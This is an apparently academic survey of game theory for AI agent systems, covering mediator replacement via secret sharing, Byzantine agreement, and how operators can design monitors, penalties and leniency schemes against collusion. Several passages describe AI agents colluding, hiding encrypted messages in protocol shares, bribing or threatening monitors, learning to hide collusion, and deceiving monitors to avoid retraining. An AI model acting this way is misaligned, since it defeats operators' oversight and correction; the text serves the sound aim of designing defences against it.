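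The definition of k-resilience assumes that the designer knows what each agent wants. Halpern doubts that this holds in large systems and gives the file-sharing network Gnutella as an example. Sharing files there had drawbacks and no benefit for the sharer. As expected, almost 70% of users shared nothing, yet the top 1% of hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. An AI agent may also behave unexpectedly, for instance because someone planted instructions in its input or because training gave it an aim the operator does not know about.

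Abraham and colleagues therefore add a second number, t, for agents whose aims are unknown. A strategy profile is t-immune if no group of up to t agents can make anyone outside the group worse off. It is (k,t)-robust if it is t-immune and if, in addition, no coalition of up to k agents can gain by deviating, whatever up to t other agents do and even with their help. Let σ be the prescribed strategies, K the coalition, T the agents with unknown aims, and τ what the deviating agents do instead. The second requirement is that no τ satisfies

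u_i(τ_K, τ_T, σ_rest) > u_i(σ_K, τ_T, σ_rest) for every agent i in K.

With t = 0 this is k-resilience.

In the committee of three reviewers, careful reading is 1-resilient. It is also 1-immune, because if one agent votes at random, the other two still agree and still get 3 points each. But if agent 3 is faulty and approves everything, agent 1 can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by approving everything too, since the two then form the majority. Careful reading is therefore not (1,1)-robust, although it meets each condition separately.

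### The thresholds

The number of agents a protocol needs depends on what else is available. Abraham and colleagues derive the thresholds below, and the last two columns apply them to ten agents.

| Number of agents | Further assumptions | Quality of the replacement | Largest k if n = 10, t = 0 | Largest k if n = 10, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | None | Exact | 3 | 2 |
| n > 2k + 3t | Punishment strategy, known payoffs | Exact | 4 | 3 |
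| n > 2k + 2t | Broadcast channels | Approximate | 4 | 3 |
| n > k + 3t | Cryptography | Approximate | 9 | 6 |
| n > k + t | Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | Approximate | 9 | 8 |

For ten agents with t = 0, the basic threshold allows k = 3, because 10 > 9. If one agent has unknown aims (t = 1), k = 3 would require more than 12 agents, so the guarantee holds only up to k = 2.

"Approximate" means that an agent can gain by deviating, but only up to a small amount ε that the designer chooses. A broadcast channel delivers the same message to everyone, so a sender cannot tell different agents different things. "Cryptography" means assuming that agents have limited computing power and cannot solve certain hard mathematical problems. A public-key infrastructure is a trusted directory that lets every agent check who signed a message.

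When the basic threshold, n > 3k + 3t, is met, the designer also does not need to know the agents' payoffs. One protocol works for every set of payoffs under which the mediator's scheme is (k,t)-robust, and it finishes within a fixed time. Not needing the payoffs matters for operators of language models, who can seldom quantify them.

All five thresholds assume that the agents talk in rounds and that every message arrives before the next round begins. They also cover only games in which each agent acts once, at the same time as the others. The theorems therefore don't cover an AI agent that takes hundreds of steps and sees what other agents have done along the way, unless the whole task can be treated as a single choice.

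### Punishment strategies

A punishment strategy is a way for the remaining agents to make every deviator worse off than in equilibrium, whatever the deviators do. In Chicken, daring is a punishment strategy against a single agent. If agent 1 breaks off the talks, agent 2 can dare, and agent 1 then gets at most 2, compared with an average of 5 under the mediator's lottery. Punishing may also hurt the punisher, since both get 0 if agent 1 dares too.

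The designer has to know the payoffs to tell whether a punishment is bad enough. In some games, no punishment exists. If two of the three code reviewers collude, for example, the third cannot bring their payoff below 4.

### Why the limit is one third

The protocols rely on secret sharing, a method of splitting a secret so that a small group of agents learns nothing about it. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, explain the standard scheme, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is 5 and any two agents should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random straight line that has the value 5 at x = 0, such as 5 + 3x. Agent 1 receives the line's value at x = 1, agent 2 its value at x = 2, and so on, so the first four shares are 8, 11, 14 and 17. Two shares determine the line and therefore the secret. One share alone is compatible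 with any secret. (Actual schemes calculate modulo a prime number, so that a share does not even hint at the secret's size.)

With three agents, agent 3 might lie and report 16 instead of 14. The shares of agents 1 and 2 then give the secret as 5, those of agents 1 and 3 give 4, and those of agents 2 and 3 give 1. Two shares support each answer, so the shares don't reveal who lied. A fourth agent's share makes it possible to identify the secret, because that share, 17, lies on the line through the shares of agents 1 and 2. Three shares now support 5, and no other line passes through more than two.

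Larger coalitions require curves of higher degree. If k = 3, any three shares must reveal nothing about the secret, so recovering it must take four. Four points determine a cubic, a curve of degree 3. With ten agents, at least seven shares are true, and they all lie on the right cubic. Two different cubics meet in at most three points, so a wrong cubic can pass through at most three true shares and the three false ones, or six in total. With nine agents, there may be only six true shares, so a wrong cubic can pass through as many shares as the right one.

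For any k, the right curve passes through at least n − k shares and a rival through at most 2k. The right curve is certain to pass through more shares than any rival if n − k > 2k, or n > 3k. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) points out that the agents can find the curve quickly with Reed–Solomon decoding, a standard error-correcting method, instead of trying every combination of shares. Agents with unknown aims can also lie and give their shares to the coalition, so they count in the same way as its members, and the bound becomes n > 3k + 3t.

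Punishment lowers the threshold because the agents only have to detect a lie, not identify who told it. Any k + 1 true shares determine the curve, so a false share cannot be consistent with all the true ones if there are at least k + 1 of them, which requires n − k > k, or n > 2k. A coalition that expects detection and punishment has no reason to lie. An agent with unknown aims may not care about punishment, so the others must still be able to correct its lies, and each such agent still adds three to the threshold, giving n > 2k + 3t.

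### From shared secrets to a shared mediator

A mediator also makes random choices and calculates recommendations from what the agents report. Secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic technique, lets the agents do this using shares of the secret numbers, without anyone seeing the numbers themselves. Each agent splits its report and sends each other agent one share. To add two secret numbers, each agent adds its own shares of them. This works because the sum of the two curves has the sum of the two secrets as its value at x = 0. Multiplication takes extra messages. With both operations, the agents can calculate anything a mediator could, and each ends up with a share of the result.

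For a random draw, every agent contributes a random number in the form of shares, and the agents combine the contributions. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one contribution is truly random. Each agent then receives the others' shares of its own recommendation, so it learns that recommendation and nobody else's.

A protocol of this kind can do no more than the mediator could. Halpern and Teague note that nobody can force an agent to enter its true information. Suppose several agents each hold a bit and want to know whether the number of 1s is odd. An agent that misreports its bit can correct the answer for itself, while everyone else gets the wrong answer, even if a trusted mediator computes it.

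### Byzantine agreement

Computer scientists already knew the one-third limit from a problem called Byzantine agreement. In Halpern's account, n soldiers must decide whether to attack or retreat, and up to t of them are traitors. The loyal soldiers must all reach the same decision. If there are no traitors and everyone starts with the same preference, the decision must follow that preference. This is easy with a mediator, since the soldiers can report their preferences and the mediator can announce the majority. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that without a mediator, agreement is possible only if fewer than a third of the soldiers are traitors.

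Three soldiers are too few to deal with one traitor. Suppose soldier 1 tells soldier 3 that it wants to attack, and soldier 2 claims that soldier 1 told it the opposite. Soldier 3 knows that one of them is lying but cannot tell which. The difficulty comes from the lies. If faulty soldiers can only fall silent, it is enough for everyone to repeat what they have heard for t + 1 rounds. If soldier 1 signs its messages, soldier 2 cannot misquote them, which is why a public-key infrastructure lowers the threshold so much.

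Abraham and colleagues use Byzantine agreement to prove that several of their thresholds are as low as they can be. They construct games in which any protocol that replaced the mediator would also solve a version of the agreement problem, so no such protocol can exist where agreement is impossible. The hard part is that the original problem takes traitors as given, while agents in a game choose how to behave, so the payoffs have to make treachery worthwhile in exactly the cases where it would prevent agreement.

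### What fails below the thresholds

If n ≤ 3k + 3t, no protocol can replace every mediator without knowledge of the agents' payoffs. Even with that knowledge, the agents cannot replace some mediators without a punishment strategy, or others within a fixed number of rounds. If n ≤ 2k + 3t, a punishment strategy and known payoffs are not always enough, even for an approximate replacement. Broadcast channels can fail to help if n ≤ 2k + 2t, and cryptography without a public-key infrastructure can fail if n ≤ k + 3t.

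Each of these results proves that the replacement fails in some game, but it may work in many others. For example, a mediator in Chicken might toss a fair coin to decide which agent dares. With n = 2, this game is well below the threshold for k = 1, yet the two agents can replace the mediator by sending each other a random bit at the same moment. Agent 1 dares if the bits match, and agent 2 dares if they differ. Neither agent can bias the result alone, and neither gains by disobeying it, because both outcomes are Nash equilibria. An operator with too few agents for the general theorem should therefore check whether its own game allows the replacement.

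### Why an agent would reveal its share

Error correction protects against lies and silence when k is below a third of n. With larger coalitions, the protocol has to give agents a reason to send their shares. Halpern and Teague consider agents that want to learn a secret and would also prefer that few others learn it. If all agents announce their shares simultaneously, an agent's announcement can help only the others, because the agent already has its own share. Silence is never worse for the agent and is sometimes better, so no agent announces its share.

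Adding more rounds does not solve this if everyone knows which round is the last. An agent has no reason to reveal anything in the last round, since nothing follows that could reward it. The others foresee this, so the round before becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Halpern and Teague prove that under these assumptions no protocol with a fixed time limit works, but a protocol with a random ending can.

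The protocol in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* makes use of this. Let f be the curve that encodes the secret f(0), which everyone knows is not zero, and let m be the number of shares needed to recover it. It is easiest to describe the protocol with a mediator first. The agents send the mediator their shares of f, signed by whoever issued them, and then every round goes as follows:

1. The mediator secretly makes the round real with probability α and a dummy otherwise.
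2. It draws a random curve g of the same degree as f, with g(0) = 0. In a real round it sets h = f + g, so that h(0) is the secret. In a dummy round it sets h = g, so that h(0) = 0.
3. It sends each agent i the value h(i) in private.
4. All agents send these values to one another at the same time and work out h(0). If it is not zero, they have the secret and stop. If it is zero, they go on to the next round. If a value is missing or does not fit, they stop for good.

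The random curve g disguises the values, so an agent cannot tell a real round from a dummy until it has sent its own value. Suppose it keeps silent. In a real round it may learn the secret while others do not. In a dummy round, its silence ends the protocol and nobody ever learns the secret. Write u_all for an agent's payoff when everyone learns the secret, u_none for when nobody does, and u_best for the most it could possibly get. Silence brings at most α × u_best + (1 − α) × u_none, and honesty brings u_all. Honesty is at least as good if

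α ≤ (u_all − u_none) / (u_best − u_none).

For example, let u_all = 3, u_none = 0 and u_best = 10. Then α can be at most 0.3. With α = ¼, staying silent is worth at most 2.5, less than the 3 from being honest, and the protocol takes four rounds on average. With α = ½, it would take two rounds on average, but staying silent could be worth 5, so the agents would have a reason to cheat.

The same condition covers coalitions too small to recover the secret by themselves (k < m). False values from their members either leave h(0) unchanged, which harms nobody, or amount to the same gamble as silence. If recovering the secret takes all n shares, the protocol withstands coalitions of up to n − 1 agents. To remove the mediator, the agents carry out steps 1 to 3 by multiparty computation and combine their own random bits to decide whether a round is real. Against coalitions of half the agents or more,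 removing the mediator relies on cryptography, so the guarantee becomes approximate.

The protocol's weak point is that choosing α requires an estimate of the agents' payoffs. If u_best is really 20, silence at α = ¼ is worth up to 5, and the protocol fails. When k < n/3, the designer does not need this estimate. The designer can set m = k + 1, and the honest agents recover the secret by error correction whatever the coalition sends. The protocol then takes two rounds on average for any payoffs under which agents do not prefer ignorance.

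### Earlier results and empty threats

Bárány showed in 1992 that four or more agents can replace a mediator if k = 1 and nobody has private information. Together with a mechanism that Forges published in 1990, this gives the bound n > 3k for single deviators. Ben-Porath (2003) used punishment to reduce the number of agents needed to three, and Heller (2005) extended the idea to coalitions. Abraham and colleagues later found that Ben-Porath's protocol cannot work in general because it ends after a fixed number of rounds, and they report similar problems in Heller's. A protocol without a fixed number of rounds does achieve what Ben-Porath claimed. In 1988, the cryptographers Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson had already published a stronger result, a protocol for groups in which up to t agents are malicious and the rest honest. Once payoffs are added, it yields n > 3k + 3t.

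Agents might not carry out a punishment they have threatened. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) illustrates the problem with someone who demands a dollar and threatens to destroy the world otherwise. Paying is part of a Nash equilibrium, even though nobody would carry out such a threat. Sequential equilibrium, a stricter concept, requires agents to act in their own interest even after events that would never happen if everyone followed the equilibrium. Gerardi showed in 2004 that five agents can replace a mediator under this concept if k = 1. The 2023 paper proves that n > 3k is enough for every k, so four agents are enough when k = 1.

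The proof depends on the assumption that when a coalition receives a message that breaks the rules, it believes the senders have deviated only towards the coalition and are still honest with everyone else. Given that belief, the coalition cannot stop the others from completing the protocol, so it gains nothing by abandoning its own part.

### When messages can arrive late

AI agents rarely work in rounds. One may wait minutes for a tool while another has already finished. In an asynchronous system like this, messages arrive eventually but may take any length of time, so an agent that refuses to answer looks the same as one that is slow. Agents can also exploit timing. In an online auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a seller can wait for a new highest bid and then submit a fake one just below it.

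Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, require the equilibrium to hold whatever the delays. Their thresholds are mostly higher:

| Number of agents | Further assumptions | Quality of the replacement | Largest k if n = 10, t = 0 | Largest k if n = 10, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n > 4k + 4t | None | Exact | 2 | 1 |
| n > 3k + 3t | Known limits on payoffs | Approximate | 3 | 2 |
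| n > 3k + 4t | Punishment strategy, known payoffs | Exact | 3 | 1 |
| n > 2k + 3t | Punishment strategy against twice as many deviators, known payoffs | Approximate | 4 | 3 |

A rough count suggests where the extra k in the first row comes from. Suppose k = 3 and there are thirteen agents. Three may never answer, so the others must be able to finish with ten shares. But the three silent agents may be honest and merely slow, in which case three of the ten shares can still be false. As in the earlier case of ten shares and a cubic, the right curve then fits seven shares and any rival fits at most six. With twelve agents, only nine shares may be available, and a rival curve can fit six of them, as many as the right one. Geffner and Halpern (2021), in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems*, prove that the threshold in the first row is the lowest possible, because whenever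 n ≤ 4(k + t), there is some scheme that the agents cannot reproduce exactly without a mediator.

Late messages also mean that the talk may never end, with each agent waiting for another. There are two ways to define an agent's action when this happens. One lets each agent leave instructions in advance, like a will, which can include punishing the others if the talk gets stuck. The other sets a default action as part of the game, and the thresholds that rely on punishment then apply only if the default is itself a punishment. An operator can often arrange this, for example by having the system reject a code change and pay nobody if the reviewers fail to reach a verdict in time.

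### The cost of private channels

The exact protocols need a private channel between every pair of agents. An agent that could listen in on the others would soon collect enough shares to work out everyone's secrets. These channels are a serious problem for an operator, because a coalition can also use them to collude, and the operator may not detect this even by reading the messages. Honest shares look like random numbers, so an agent can choose its "random" numbers to carry an encrypted message to an accomplice.

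A k-resilient scheme survives this because the definition of k-resilience already allows coalition members to talk. Schemes that are stable only because the agents cannot talk are at risk, as in the four-agent game with the PASS and PUNISH options.

Underestimating the size of a coalition also does more harm when private channels replace the mediator. When ten agents run a protocol designed for k = 3, any four shares recover a secret. Four colluding agents can therefore read every report and every recommendation, whereas with a mediator they would know only their own reports and recommendations. An operator whose agents are all copies of one model may have little idea what k to plan for.

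Making the channels public does not remove the difficulty, because the agents can still run the cryptographic protocols by encrypting their messages, and the operator then sees only that they are talking. If the operator requires messages that everyone can read, the agents may lose useful communication. Dai and Merotto give an example with competing firms that each know something about demand. When they talk in public, they all prefer to send the same message, so the messages carry no information. A mediator can still obtain informative reports in some of these cases, because it can make what it tells a firm depend on that firm's report.

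Lepinski, Micali and colleagues designed protocols that prevent members of a coalition from communicating with each other. The protocols require sealed envelopes and a ballot box that can be trusted to shuffle them, and Abraham and colleagues point out that agents on the internet have no equivalent of the envelopes.

In their work on the thresholds, Abraham and colleagues accept that a protocol moves trust elsewhere instead of removing it. The agents no longer have to trust a mediator, but they must trust the channels and, for some thresholds, the directory of public keys. Parties that meet on the internet and keep changing partners may find that easier than agreeing on an intermediary. An operator that runs all the agents can usually run the mediator too, and a mediator requires no channels between the agents. Replacing the mediator therefore makes most sense when the agents work for different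 operators, none of which would trust another to run it.

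## Theory of monitors that must themselves be kept honest

Getting the three code reviewers to read carefully takes a monitor that detects deviations and a penalty that the agents would rather avoid. A mediator that only makes recommendations cannot do this, and neither can a protocol that replaces the mediator.

### When a penalty deters

Suppose a deviation brings an agent a gain g. With probability p, a monitor detects it, and the agent then forfeits the gain and suffers a penalty F. On average, deviating is worth (1 − p)g − pF, while complying is worth 0. The penalty therefore deters the agent if

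pF > (1 − p)g.

For each member of a colluding pair in the committee, g = 1. If the monitor re-reads one change in ten, p = 0.05, so F must exceed 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 points. (If a reviewer keeps its point even when caught, the condition becomes pF > g and F must exceed 20, as in the earlier example.)

This assumes that the monitor identifies both members. If it catches only one and the two share their gains, the other still has its one-point gain to share. The condition becomes pF > (2 − p)g, so the fine must exceed 39 points.

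A large penalty can make up for infrequent checks, a trade-off that the economist Gary Becker described in 1968. If the penalty is capped, checks must be more frequent. A monitor deters deviation when p > g / (g + F), where p is the probability of catching a deviation, g is the gain from an uncaught one, and F is the penalty. If a reviewer can gain 1 point by deviating and lose at most 9, the monitor must catch more than one deviation in ten. If re-reading a change exposes a deviation only half the time, the monitor must re-read more than a fifth of all changes. Experiments are needed to measure how often a real monitor catches a coalition.

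### What an AI agent can lose

Idowu and colleagues list several penalties for AI agents. An operator can lower an agent's reward or score, take away its tools, memory or means of communication, or exclude it from work temporarily or permanently. Whether any of these amounts to a large F depends on what the agent wants and how long it lasts.

A reviewer that gets 3 points per change and values future points loses 21 points if the operator excludes it from seven changes, which is enough to deter it. But a language-model agent often runs for a single task, and the next instance starts with no memory of the last. If an instance is indifferent to what happens to its successors, exclusion doesn't deter it. A developer can also evade an exclusion. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a "Model A" that returns with a clean reputation as "Model A.1" after a 1% change to its parameters.

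By contrast, penalties during training change the agent's behaviour directly, even if the agent doesn't anticipate them. In a simulation by Chica and colleagues, which Idowu and colleagues describe, pricing algorithms learned to collude until the researchers changed the learning rule to penalise prices above the market average. As the penalty grew, collusion fell almost to zero. But an operator can penalise only the collusion it detects, so training may also teach agents to hide their collusion, which lowers p.

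The prospect of retraining deters an agent only if the agent wants to keep aims that retraining would change. F might be very large for such an agent, but the agent would also have a strong reason to deceive the monitor.

The formula also assumes that the agent knows roughly how large p is and weighs the gain and the penalty on a single scale. An agent that wants a particular security hole in the product may not care about points. F is then 0, and the condition fails for any p below 1. The operator can't deter this agent, so it has to stop the deviation from succeeding, for example by having someone else check the code before release.

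### Bribes, threats and shared aims

A monitor may itself have reasons to stay silent. If it receives a reward R for each report, it reports a deviation only if

R > b + h + s,

where b is the bribe it could get for silence, h is the harm it expects from retaliation, and s is the value it places on the deviation's success. A monitor that shares the agents' aims has a positive s and may stay silent without a bribe or a threat.

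The agent will pay the monitor up to g + F for silence, because if reported it would lose its gain, g, and incur the penalty, F. A larger penalty therefore increases the bribe the agent is willing to pay. With g = 1 and F = 20, one reviewer would pay up to 21 points and a colluding pair up to 42. The operator could offer the monitor more than that for a report, but the monitor would then profit from false accusations unless it had to supply evidence that the operator can check.

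*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), the working paper behind Tirole's 1986 article on collusion in organisations, analyses a principal who hires a supervisor to watch an agent. The agent chooses how hard to work, and the supervisor observes something about that effort and reports to the principal, who pays both. If the principal can see every payment between the supervisor and the agent, a fixed wage is enough to keep the supervisor honest, because the supervisor's income does not depend on the report.

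Tirole then lets the supervisor and the agent make a deal that the principal cannot see. In his example, a production engineer samples a worker's pieces for faults, and the principal observes only that the pieces arrive. Suppose the worker gets 10 points minus 2 for each reported fault, and the engineer gets a fixed 5. If the sample contains three faults, an honest report gives them 4 + 5 = 9 points together, while a report of no faults gives them 15, leaving an extra 6 to share.

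The principal could pay the engineer 2 points for each reported fault, which would make the engineer and worker's combined pay 15 whatever the report. They would then gain nothing by hiding faults, but they would also gain nothing from good work, so they could agree in advance that the worker will take no care. Tirole concludes that in this example the principal cannot get information from a supervisor at any price and would not hire one.

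He does not expect supervisors to be useless in general. If the principal later observes something related to quality, it can tie the supervisor's pay to it. For instance, an operator could reduce a monitor's reward when users find a bug in code the monitor cleared. In the extreme case, the supervisor bears all the gains and losses from the work, and collusion costs the principal nothing if the supervisor doesn't mind the risk. Faure-Grimaud et al. (2005), in *Risk Averse Supervisors and the Efficiency of Collusion*, find that the cost of fighting collusion rises steadily with the supervisor's aversion to risk.

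The supervisor can also take a bribe not to look at all. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extend Tirole's model to cover such bribes and find that the principal can ignore them if supervision is cheap and likely to reveal something. The equivalent for an AI monitor would be to leave the logs unread rather than misreport them.

Tirole notes that hidden payments are seldom made in money and that long relationships make such deals easier to keep. He sees this as one reason firms use outside consultants and some civil services rotate their officials. Idowu and colleagues propose that operators of AI systems likewise rotate both the agents and the monitors.

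Retaliation is a separate problem, because an agent with nothing to offer a monitor can still threaten it. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies an agent that can credibly threaten to punish a monitor it suspects of reporting. If the operator investigates only after a report, every investigation exposes the monitor. The operator can protect the monitor by sometimes investigating without a report and sometimes ignoring one. For example, if it investigates three-quarters of the time after a report and a quarter of the time otherwise, an agent under investigation has more reason to suspect a report but cannot be sure there was one. However, the operator then ignores some true reports and investigates some innocent agents.

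Adding a second monitor to watch the first may not help either. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, considers a chain in which each monitor watches the one before it, and any two neighbours can make a deal to avoid a punishment. He finds that monitoring is impossible, however long the chain is, if the monitors have no ethical motives and there is a limit on rewards and punishments.

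### What a side contract can do

Members of a coalition also have to deal with each other, and each may know things that the others do not. Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, study how a principal can use this. Their agents have private information, such as the cost of doing a job, and can agree secretly on what to tell the principal. Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, set out the order of moves in this kind of model:

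1. Each agent learns its own private information.
2. The principal offers a contract that assigns work and payments according to the agents' reports.
3. Each agent accepts or refuses.
4. A third party offers the agents a side contract.
5. Each agent accepts or refuses. If any refuses, there is no collusion and each agent decides for itself what to report.
6. If all accept, they carry out the side contract, which determines what they will tell the principal and what they will pay one another.
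7. The agents report to the principal, and its contract takes effect.

The third party represents whatever process the agents use to reach an agreement. It knows no more about the agents' costs than the principal does, so the side contract can depend only on what they tell it. An agent with low costs has a reason to exaggerate them to both its partners and the principal. The coalition must therefore pay its members to be honest, and these payments can use up the gain from colluding. The side contract also comes too late to affect whether the agents accept the principal's contract.

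A contract is collusion-proof if the agents cannot gain from any side contract that they would all accept. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) proves that the principal loses nothing by considering only contracts that are collusion-proof in a weak sense, because the principal can write into its own contract whatever the agents would achieve through a side contract.

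The cost of preventing collusion depends on whether the agents' private information is related. If it is unrelated, the principal can prevent collusion for free in the setting Laffont and Martimort studied in 1997. If it is related, the principal could normally check one report against another. For instance, if two agents always have the same cost, the principal can punish both when their reports differ. Colluding agents defeat this check by telling the same lie, and preventing that is costly in their 2000 model, which has two agents. Che and Kim show that this cost usually disappears with three or more agents who are indifferent to risk.

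They illustrate their method with a buyer who needs one job done by one of two suppliers. Each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only that supplier knows it. In an ordinary auction, the lower bidder wins and receives the higher bid, so the buyer pays 2/3 on average. If the suppliers collude, the loser bids 1 and the buyer pays 1.

Che and Kim have the buyer pay a fixed 2/3 to the supplier that *loses*, which must then pay the winner's bid to have the job done. A supplier with cost c does best to bid ½ + c/3. If the costs are 0.3 and 0.6, the bids are 0.6 and 0.7. The winner earns 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and the loser keeps 2/3 − 0.6, or about 0.07. Whatever the suppliers agree between themselves, together they get 2/3 from the buyer and bear the cost of the job. The auction already gives the job to the cheaper supplier, so they can't gain by colluding.

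This protects the buyer by making the suppliers bear the risk. If their costs are 0.9 and 0.95, the bids are 0.8 and about 0.82, and both suppliers lose money. Each supplier still expects a profit when it signs, but must be able to absorb a loss. To apply the method to code review, an operator would have to pay the committee a fixed fee and charge it for the damage from every bug it let through, which requires agents that can lose something. The coalition also has less internal difficulty if the agents can read each other's logs, because they then have less private information to lie about.

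### Testing the monitor in secret

Laffont and Martimort take the agents' private information as given. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) has the principal create private information and use it to make a monitor do its job. The 2010 manuscript opens with a restaurant owner who wants an employee to count the till each night. He has no reason to count if she pays him a fixed wage, and if she pays him for finding a mismatch, he will always claim to have found one. She can instead secretly take money from the till on some nights, and pay him only if he reports a mismatch on those nights and none on the others.

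The same idea works when a monitor watches a worker. Suppose that working costs the worker 1 point and checking costs the monitor 1 point. A monitor that checks sees whether the worker worked, while one that does not check learns nothing. The operator acts as mediator and proceeds as follows:

1. It privately tells the worker to work with probability 0.8 and to shirk with probability 0.2.
2. It tells the monitor to check with probability 0.25 and otherwise to rest. It doesn't reveal the worker's instruction.
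3. The monitor reports whether the worker worked.
4. The operator compares the report with the worker's instruction and pays both agents. If it told the monitor to rest, it pays nothing.

The payments after a check are:

| Worker's instruction | Report: "worked" | Report: "shirked" |
|---|---|---|
| **Work** | Monitor 1.5, worker 5 | Monitor 0, worker 0 |
| **Shirk** | Monitor 0, worker 0 | Monitor 6, worker 0 |

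The monitor does best by checking and telling the truth, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 6 − 1 = 1.4. Without checking, always reporting "worked" gives it 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and always reporting "shirked" gives it 0.2 × 6 = 1.2.

The worker does not know when the monitor will check. If told to work, it expects 0.25 × 5 − 1 = 0.25 from working and 0 from shirking, so it works. If told to shirk, it gets no pay either way and saves the effort by shirking. (With these probabilities, Rahman's version pays the monitor 1.25 instead of 1.5 and 5 instead of 6, and pays the worker 4 instead of 5, which leaves both agents indifferent between obeying and disobeying. The higher payments here give them a positive reason to obey.)

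The worker has to shirk occasionally, or the monitor would know the answer without looking. The operator can make these tests rarer, but the reward for a correct report of "shirked" must then be larger. If the operator tests one time in a hundred, the reward must be at least 100 points. Rahman also shows that when payments must stay between −z and z, a scheme can work only if the gain g from each deviation is at most z times the total change the deviation causes in the probabilities of the reports. For a deviation that makes a bad report more likely by p and a good one less likely by p, the condition is g ≤ 2pz. This is the deterrence condition for an agent that keeps its gain, where the penalty is 2z, the difference between the best and worst payments.

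A monitor can be tested without wasting any work. Rahman suggests asking the worker to do something harmless that the monitor can observe, such as changing the colour of his socks. American airport security similarly superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' X-ray screens. An operator could have the agent that writes the code plant a known bug, and remove it before release.

Rahman also answers the worry that every monitor needs another monitor above it. If the monitor finds a lazier way of checking that produces the same reports with the same probabilities, whatever the worker does, the lazier method will still expose a worker that shirks, so the operator does not need to prevent it. If the lazier method changes the reports in some situation, the operator can create that situation in a secret test and use payments to penalise the change.

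The scheme fails if the two agents compare instructions. A worker told to work can tell the monitor so and then shirk, and the monitor can report "worked" without looking. This raises the monitor's expected payoff from 1.4 to 2.4 and the worker's from 0.25 to 1.25. The reports always match the instructions, so the monitor looks perfectly accurate to the operator even though no work gets done. Rahman points out that keeping the instructions private is still an equilibrium, but the payments give the agents no reason to prefer it.

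Rahman offers a partial repair, which is to pay the worker as well when the monitor wrongly reports that it worked. This gives the worker a reason to lie about its instruction, and the monitor no reason to believe it. But the monitor can still pay the worker for the truth. Rahman says that adding a second worker makes collusion-proof incentives possible. The operator sometimes tells one of the two workers to shirk, and if the monitor gets one worker's instruction wrong, it pays a penalty to the other worker. All payments among the three add up to zero. This scheme suits a business partnership, whose members share the value of what they produce and so lose by shirking together. Agents that don't care about the quality of the product would still save effort if all three compared instructions.

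### When an intermediary cannot help a coalition

An operator may not know what side contracts its agents can make or who arranges them. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, therefore ask when an intermediary with unknown aims, such as a cartel or a platform, cannot change the outcome. Agents let the intermediary act for them, and in the hardest case, if any agent withdraws, the intermediary can direct all the others to punish it.

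The outcome is safe from such an intermediary if and only if the game is an "enforcement game" or can be turned into one by rescaling the agents' payoffs. In an enforcement game, each agent has a prescribed action that guarantees it at least its normal payoff, whatever the others do. The total payoff is also higher when everyone takes the prescribed action than in any other case. Any other plan therefore gives at least one agent less than it could guarantee itself, so that agent refuses to take part.

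The conditions also rule out smaller coalitions. If some agents deviate, the total falls while each agent outside the coalition still gets at least its normal payoff, so the coalition loses as a group. Where the conditions hold without rescaling, even side payments within the coalition can't make the deviation worthwhile for all its members.

The committee of reviewers fails both conditions. A reviewer that reads while the other two do not gets 1 point instead of 3, and the total is 12 when nobody reads and 9 when everyone does. The operator could give each reviewer a flat 4 points, re-read one change in ten, and deduct 21 points for each bug found this way that the reviewer had passed. A reviewer that read would then get 3 points whatever the others did, and one that stopped reading would average 4 − 21/20 = 2.95.

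With these payments, reading is also each reviewer's best choice regardless of what the others do. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg show that making an action best in this sense is neither necessary nor sufficient to get agents to take it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent does best to defect whatever the other does, yet an intermediary that can punish withdrawal can get both to cooperate. In other games, an operator can secure the outcome it wants with fines that are often much smaller than those needed to make compliance best in every case. The operator still has to observe enough to impose the fines, and the agents still have to care about them.

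### Leniency and whistleblowing

Competition authorities also try to turn cartel members against each other through leniency programmes, under which the first firm to report the cartel escapes punishment. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros, but the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros because it had revealed the cartel.

Suppose each of two colluding agents gains 10 if nobody catches them, the chance of detection is 0.1 and the penalty is 50. Staying silent is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the penalty alone doesn't deter them. The first agent to report gets immunity and a payoff of 0, so an agent that trusts its partner stays silent. But if it thinks the partner will report with probability r, silence is worth 4(1 − r) − 50r, and reporting becomes the better choice once r exceeds 4/54, or about 7%.

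Idowu and colleagues propose that platforms give immunity to the first AI agent that abandons a collusive scheme and hands over its logs, and smaller benefits to agents that report later. They describe a rule by Banerjee (2023) for pricing algorithms, which compensates the first agent to cut its price, but only if the others then cut theirs to punish it. If the promise of compensation works, the agents return to competitive prices and the platform never has to pay. Idowu and colleagues also suggest bounties for agents that report others, and separate agents whose only task is to look for collusion.

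Proponents of offering immunity to AI agents that report collusion raise several objections to the idea. An agent may file false reports against its competitors, and the operator may struggle to check a report that consists of an opaque summary or a probability. Human whistleblowers can supply emails and documents, and they know they are taking part in a cartel. An AI agent may have learned to collude without representing it as collusion, in which case it has nothing to confess. Agents may also learn to shut out a partner that has reported before, so an agent that expects many more chances to collude may turn down immunity.

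Agents could collude and then take turns reporting each other to collect the bounties. They gain from this whenever the bounty for one exceeds the penalty for the other, so the operator has to keep the bounty below the penalty. If a restart wipes out the penalty, the agents gain from any bounty, however small.

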